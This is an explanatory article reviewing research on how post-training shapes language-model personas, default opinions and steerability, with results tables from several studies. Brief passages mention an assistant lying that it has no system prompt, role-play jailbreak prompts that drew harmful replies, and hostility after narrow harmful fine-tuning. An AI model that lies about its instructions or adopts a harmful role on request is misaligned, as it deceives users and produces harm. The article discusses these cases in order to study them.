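Similarity is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a high score can also mean that a character repeats itself. But human raters also rated the curved path higher for naturalness when the characters were widely separated, giving it 3.91 out of 5 and the straight line 3.18. For similar characters, the two paths nearly coincide, and their ratings were close (3.72 and 3.65). The experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

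A model that samples evenly from the two characters replies as the paediatrician half the time and as the lawyer the other half. Each reply is coherent, and the model behaves like neither blend. When a user complains that an assistant is "averaged out" because it hedges everything, the cause may be a contradictory blend, a deliberately moderate character, or training that favours cautious wording. One hedged reply isn't enough to tell which.

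### What developers ask for

Anthropic's published aims include standards for individual answers as well as traits of manner. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, the company's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, had a model criticise and revise its own answers using written principles, such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. In May 2023, Anthropic published the constitution it used for Claude. The lecture stresses that this document was used in training and does not describe how the finished model behaves. Testing is needed to find out how often the model follows it.

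Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer post, adds that the company trains Claude to converse naturally and respond with warmth and empathy. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character. They mention traits that few fictional characters have, such as comfort with being switched off and uncertainty about one's own nature, and suggest adding stories about characters with these traits to the training text.

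Some of these aims require more consistency than others. Every reply should be truthful and avoid encouraging violence, so evaluations should report how often replies fail to meet these standards. One bad reply in a thousand still matters, even if the average is excellent. Warmth should depend on the situation, since a message about a death calls for more of it than a question about a spreadsheet. Word choice, examples and jokes can vary freely as long as the replies remain good.

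An exception to a standard meant for every reply may also spread to other situations. Suppose a developer wants an assistant to keep its system prompt secret. It could train the assistant to say either that it doesn't know of any instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, because a character who lies about one thing is more likely to lie about others.

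## Does training in one outlook make others harder to reach?

Training an assistant towards one outlook changes its default behaviour and may also change its steerability, meaning how faithfully it takes on another outlook on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of a vegan user and an assistant that recommends recipes with animal products by default. If the assistant switches to vegan recipes once it learns that the user is vegan, its default is narrow but its steerability is intact. If it keeps suggesting chicken, its steerability is impaired, and tests of its default behaviour would not reveal this.

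Bayes' rule suggests how a narrow default could make an assistant harder to steer. Suppose an instruction to argue for some view multiplies the odds of that view by 10,000. An assistant that expresses the view 1% of the time by default will then express it 99% of the time when told to. If further training lowers the default rate to one in a million, the same instruction raises it only to about 1%. A test of default behaviour would show almost no difference between the assistant before and after that training.

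### Opinions in released models

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. The options are treated as steps on a scale, and a model's score falls the further its probabilities would have to move along that scale to match the group's answers. A perfect match scores 1. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores 0.

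| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned with RLHF) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The tuned model was closer to liberals than to conservatives, but it was further from every group than the base model was. It often put nearly all its probability on one answer (over 99% approval of Joe Biden, for instance), and real groups are rarely that unanimous.

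Santurkar and colleagues also told the models to answer as members of particular groups. Most models moved modestly closer to the group, but the gaps between groups remained. These models are now very old, and nobody can say how much any one part of their training contributed to the differences between them.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can be steered with examples. In a typical task, the prompt contains several of one person's answers, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Of 76 comparisons, the tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 and more accurate in 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, it was more accurate in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. Tuned models can still use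 examples that show what the task is, but they do worse with examples that contain new information about a person.

The drops in accuracy were often small. On the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. But Gemma's average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, because the tuned version was much more confident in its wrong answers.

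Sorensen and colleagues also wrote 22 tasks, each with many valid answers that a program could check, and drew 100 replies per task. The table shows the average number of different valid answers.

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When given only a description, the base models mostly failed to give valid answers, while the tuned models gave valid answers but repeated them. With three examples, the base models did much better than the tuned models.

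The last column shows the remedy that gives the paper its name, which fine-tunes the base model on data from more than 40 sources, many of them collections of one person's answers. Each training text has a description followed by many outputs in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits the description. For later outputs, it does best by learning from the earlier ones. On new data, the resulting models matched the spread of target answers better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one.

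On standard tests of ability, though, models tuned with this method perform about as well as the base models and generally worse than the ordinary tuned ones. They also often ignore requests such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues leave open whether companies can offer models this steerable and still keep their safety constraints.

### Training towards one pole

Released base and tuned models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what caused a loss of steerability, so Dierking and colleagues did the training themselves. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, or a preference for clear plans versus comfort with uncertainty. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

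For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes twelve runs per model. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept back 1,536, including every question about work and family. They then made three measurements on the questions they had kept back:

- the default, which is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained pole's answer when the prompt names no view;
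- steerability, the share on which it gives the right answer for both poles when told to follow each in turn;
- recognition, the share on which it can tell, for both poles, which answer matches a description of the pole.

A model that always picks the trained pole's answer scores zero on steerability and recognition, while random guessing would score about 25%.

SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 produced the same pattern. In Llama, the default rose from 50% to 100%, while recognition fell from 76% to 11% and steerability from 88% to 0.9%. The default starts at 50% by construction, because the average includes a run towards each pole. Topic made hardly any difference. On work and family questions, which the model was never trained on, the default was 99% and steerability was 1%.

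The damage was much milder when Llama answered in its own words. Another language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side in question.

| SFT updates | Multiple-choice steerability | Default answer, towards the trained pole | Answer when told to take the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
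| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the model chose the trained answer on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. But when it had to write a few sentences for the opposite side, its writing still leaned toward that side on average. All the training used multiple-choice questions, so part of the collapse in steerability must be a habit tied to that format. The rest is a real loss, because the model also became harder to steer in free-form writing.

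The DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini show most clearly that a one-sided default can come with good or bad steerability, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. The default became almost completely one-sided at every penalty strength, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with the weakest (β = 0.05).

The results for RLHF on Llama were less consistent. As the penalty weight β fell from 0.2 to 0.02, the default rose from 52% to 90%. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and faster when the penalty was weaker. In free-form answers, however, steerability fell to 4.31 at β = 0.1 but only to 5.38 at β = 0.001, the weakest penalty. I would not read much into the runs with strong penalties, because training had evidently disturbed more than the model's values. At β = 0.1, the model put only 13% of its probability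 on the two answer letters, and the judge accepted only 69% of its free-form answers.

The researchers also trained reward models on labels from raters who disagreed. When 75% of the labels favoured one pole, the default at β = 0.001 was 93%, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). When 55% did, the default was 70%.

### Can't or won't?

A model that fails to answer from a requested view may not recognise which answer fits that view, or may recognise it and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. In most steering failures, the model also failed to recognise the right answer to the same question, which points to "can't". On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised the right answers and still didn't give them.

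They then tried to repair the twelve collapsed Llama models by training them only on recognition questions, which describe a pole and ask which answer matches it, without telling the model to adopt the pole. Recognition rose from 11% to 94% and steerability from 0.9% to 95%. Free-form steerability rose to 6.63, above where it had started. The default remained at 90% across the twelve runs, staying at 92% or more in ten but falling to 74% in one and 35% in another.

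The result suggests that developers can restore steerability without giving up the default they wanted. But it doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so the training may have just taught the models to pay attention to a stated principle again. A useful control would be to train on recognition questions about a different dimension, or in a very different format, and see whether steerability still returned.

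Another possible explanation is that the repair weakened the default without changing the default measure, which counts the questions on which the trained answer is more probable, regardless of the margin. If the repair cut the odds in favour of the trained answer from 1,000,000:1 to 10:1, the measure wouldn't change, but an instruction could override the trained answer far more easily. The free-form default did weaken, from 6.09 to 5.44.

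Recognition looks less central in a second experiment, in which Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on Pew questions where very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. Before training, recognition was only 13% but steerability was 46%, so the model often followed a group's view on questions where it failed the recognition test. Training towards one group lowered steerability to 31% but, unlike in the first experiment, raised recognition to 33%. Recognition training again repaired the loss, bringing both measures to about 65%, with the default at 90%.

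### Personas that run together

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice models give by default with the advice people give. It sorts replies to 1,280 Reddit requests for advice into five approaches: supportive, constructively challenging, practical, comforting in a way that bypasses the person's own judgment, and harsh with no way forward. Of the human replies, 46.2% were supportive, compared with 91.3% to 99.8% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, depending on the model. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for the models.

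In Olmo 3 7B, on a larger set of requests, the supportive share was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after SFT, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% in the final model. Most of the shift came at SFT, as did the losses of variety on contested topics in the same model family.

Training a model to copy people is a poor way to make its advice more varied. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the final Olmo model on the human replies, its advice became as varied as the humans' advice. But where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the model's replies were merely harsh. In a blind test, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked the fine-tuned models above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

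The researchers got better results by having the model write its own replies, guided by the approach in the human ones. They trained it on the replies that best matched that approach, then used reinforcement learning to improve quality. In a second test with 159 raters, this model beat the original 56.3% of the time on which reply was expected to help more in the longer term, and 49.5% of the time on which the person would want to hear now. The raters also thought it slightly more likely to do harm, although the model judges had predicted less harm.

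The original model seems to have had more information about the right approach than it used. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state before it replied picked the fitting approach out of three with 65.4% accuracy, while the replies themselves matched it only 30.8% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. The model's poor match looks more like a tendency not to use the fitting approach than an inability to identify it. However, a classifier that saw only the input's word representations reached 59.9%, so the model's own processing may have added little information.

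*The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase, persona collapse, for a failure of steerability. The researchers gave eight tuned models 1,144 invented people to play, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire for each person, and the researchers compared the results with answers from 2,058 Americans.

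Their coverage measure, the share of real respondents who have at least one simulated person close by, ranged from 6% to 80%. Even the model with 80% coverage varied along only about half as many independent dimensions as people do (7.3 against 14.4). Adding more simulated people hardly helped.

These models did respond to their instructions, often too strongly. In every model that followed the assigned personality traits closely, simulated people with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a difference of two "huge". But on 131 moral questions, a simulated person's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in the answers. The personality questionnaire asked about the traits directly, whereas the models had to work out what a person's politics implied for the moral questions.

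Extra training for role-play made the personality results worse. CoSER-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fine-tuned on characters from literature. Its coverage was 16%, compared with 47% for the original, and it answered "3" on the five-point scale 83.7% of the time. But it used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral questions.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test any base models, so they don't blame post-training for the overall problem. Their invented people are also random combinations of attributes from many countries. Even a perfect simulator of those people might not reproduce a sample of Americans, so the coverage figures are hard to interpret on their own.

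Post-training can also make a model respond more to a description of a person. Zhou and colleagues found that SFT strengthened the effects of personal attributes in Olmo 3 in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, though the effect of gender shrank. But when they compared models with human surveys, the more responsive version of a model could fit real people worse, mostly because its answers were too extreme.

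Steerability can also fade within a conversation. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Personas?* that models gradually lose an assigned persona over long dialogues and drift back towards their ordinary replies, especially when they also have a task to complete. Costa and Vicente propose in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, the hostility of assistants trained this way may be partly due to a failure to simulate anyone consistently, and not just to a change of character.

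### Setting the share of each view

Recognition training leaves the one-sided default in place. For questions where a developer wants several views to appear unprompted, Dierking and colleagues propose a change to the training objective. Ordinary RLHF with a weak KL penalty can drive out a view that earns only slightly less reward than another. Their objective adds a second penalty, with strength λ:

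average reward − β KL(model‖reference) − λ KL(shares of views‖target shares)

The developer chooses the target shares. Write g(s) for the share of view s at the ordinary RLHF optimum and t(s) for its target. At the new optimum, the share of s is proportional to

g(s)^(1 − a) × t(s)^a, where a = λ ÷ (λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one view 98% and another 2%, and the target is an even split. If λ equals β, then a is 0.5 and the shares become 87.5% and 12.5%. If λ is nine times β, they become about 60% and 40%.

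The new objective keeps the relative probabilities of replies that express the same view, because it multiplies them all by the same factor. If RLHF made one reply for the minority view three times as probable as another, it is still three times as probable under the new objective. The model therefore still learns to argue each view well, as measured by the reward model.

With λ fixed, a view that has a positive target can't vanish just because β gets smaller. As β shrinks, the odds between two views approach their target odds multiplied by exp(reward gap ÷ λ), where the reward gap is the difference in reward between the best reply for each view. For an even target and a gap of 1, that gives 73% to 27% when λ is 1, but 22,000 to 1 when λ is 0.1. So a view with lower reward can still become very rare unless λ is large compared with the differences in reward.

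Stance-distribution matching uses a language model to rate each reply on a seven-point scale between two poles, then compares the pooled ratings from many questions with the target. A model could therefore meet the target by always taking one side on some questions and always the other on the rest. Dierking and colleagues think this pooled target is arguably the more natural one, because in deployment it matters how often views appear across all relevant prompts. Users who keep asking about one topic might disagree.

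They tried the method twice on a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning. In one run, the reward favoured competition and material success, and the target concerned attitudes to authority. The model's default probability for the rewarded pole rose from 43% to 97%, while its divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the reward favoured indulgence and the target concerned individualism. The probability rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

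This is a small test, and the same judge both guided the training and scored the result. Both targets also set the share of balanced answers to zero, so the training discouraged replies that set out both sides fairly, which many users may want. The researchers didn't measure whether the method preserves steerability, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it does.

### When should the default hold?

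Developers have good reasons to want a default that is hard to change. An assistant isn't reliably honest if it starts lying when someone tells it to play a liar. Lu and colleagues' role-playing prompts, which drew harmful replies most of the time, worked because the models took on the roles they were given. Santurkar and colleagues warned that making models easy to steer towards opinions could also deepen polarisation and create echo chambers, since a model that adopts any user's politics will mostly confirm what that user already believes.

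Steerability matters for questions on which reasonable people differ, because no default can suit both a user who puts family obligations first and one who puts personal freedom first. An assistant that can't leave its default serves only the users who share it. It would be worse if the assistant couldn't tell which answer a collectivist would give, because then it couldn't explain that view to an individualist or help someone prepare for a debate. Such an assistant would also be bad at following written principles, which developers increasingly rely on to guide a finished model.

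Training an assistant to be honest and avoid serious harm conflicts less than it might seem with keeping it able to represent many outlooks, because the two aims mostly concern different behaviour. An assistant can write the best case for a policy, labelled as such, without asserting anything false. It can help a user plan a life around duty to relatives without becoming more willing to help with a crime. Developers could therefore train hard for honesty and against serious harm, and test separately whether the assistant can still represent views it doesn't hold by default. However, one-sided training can affect behaviour it didn't target. When Dierking and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions about a handful of topics, free-form answers on other topics changed too, so developers can't assume that training one kind of behaviour will leave others unchanged.

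Their experiments are much harsher than ordinary post-training. Every example in an SFT run pushed the model in the same direction on one value, and the model trained on the full set three times. Companies mix many aims and kinds of data, including requests to write in other voices, which give a model practice in departing from its default. We therefore can't use the fall from 88% to 0.9% to estimate what happens to a commercial assistant. The losses of up to about two points on the World Values Survey are a better guide to the size of the effect on accuracy because they come from models that companies released, though those models have at most 14 billion parameters.

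Real training resembles the laboratory runs more closely when its data consistently favour one side, whether or not anyone intended it. This can happen when raters share a background or one teacher model writes most of the examples. In the RLHF experiment, a 75% majority produced the same default as unanimity. A developer can check for the problem by running steering and recognition prompts on each checkpoint, along with the usual tests of default behaviour. In the Llama runs, a check after 48 updates would have found that multiple-choice steerability had already fallen to 27%, while the model could still argue the opposite side well in its own words.
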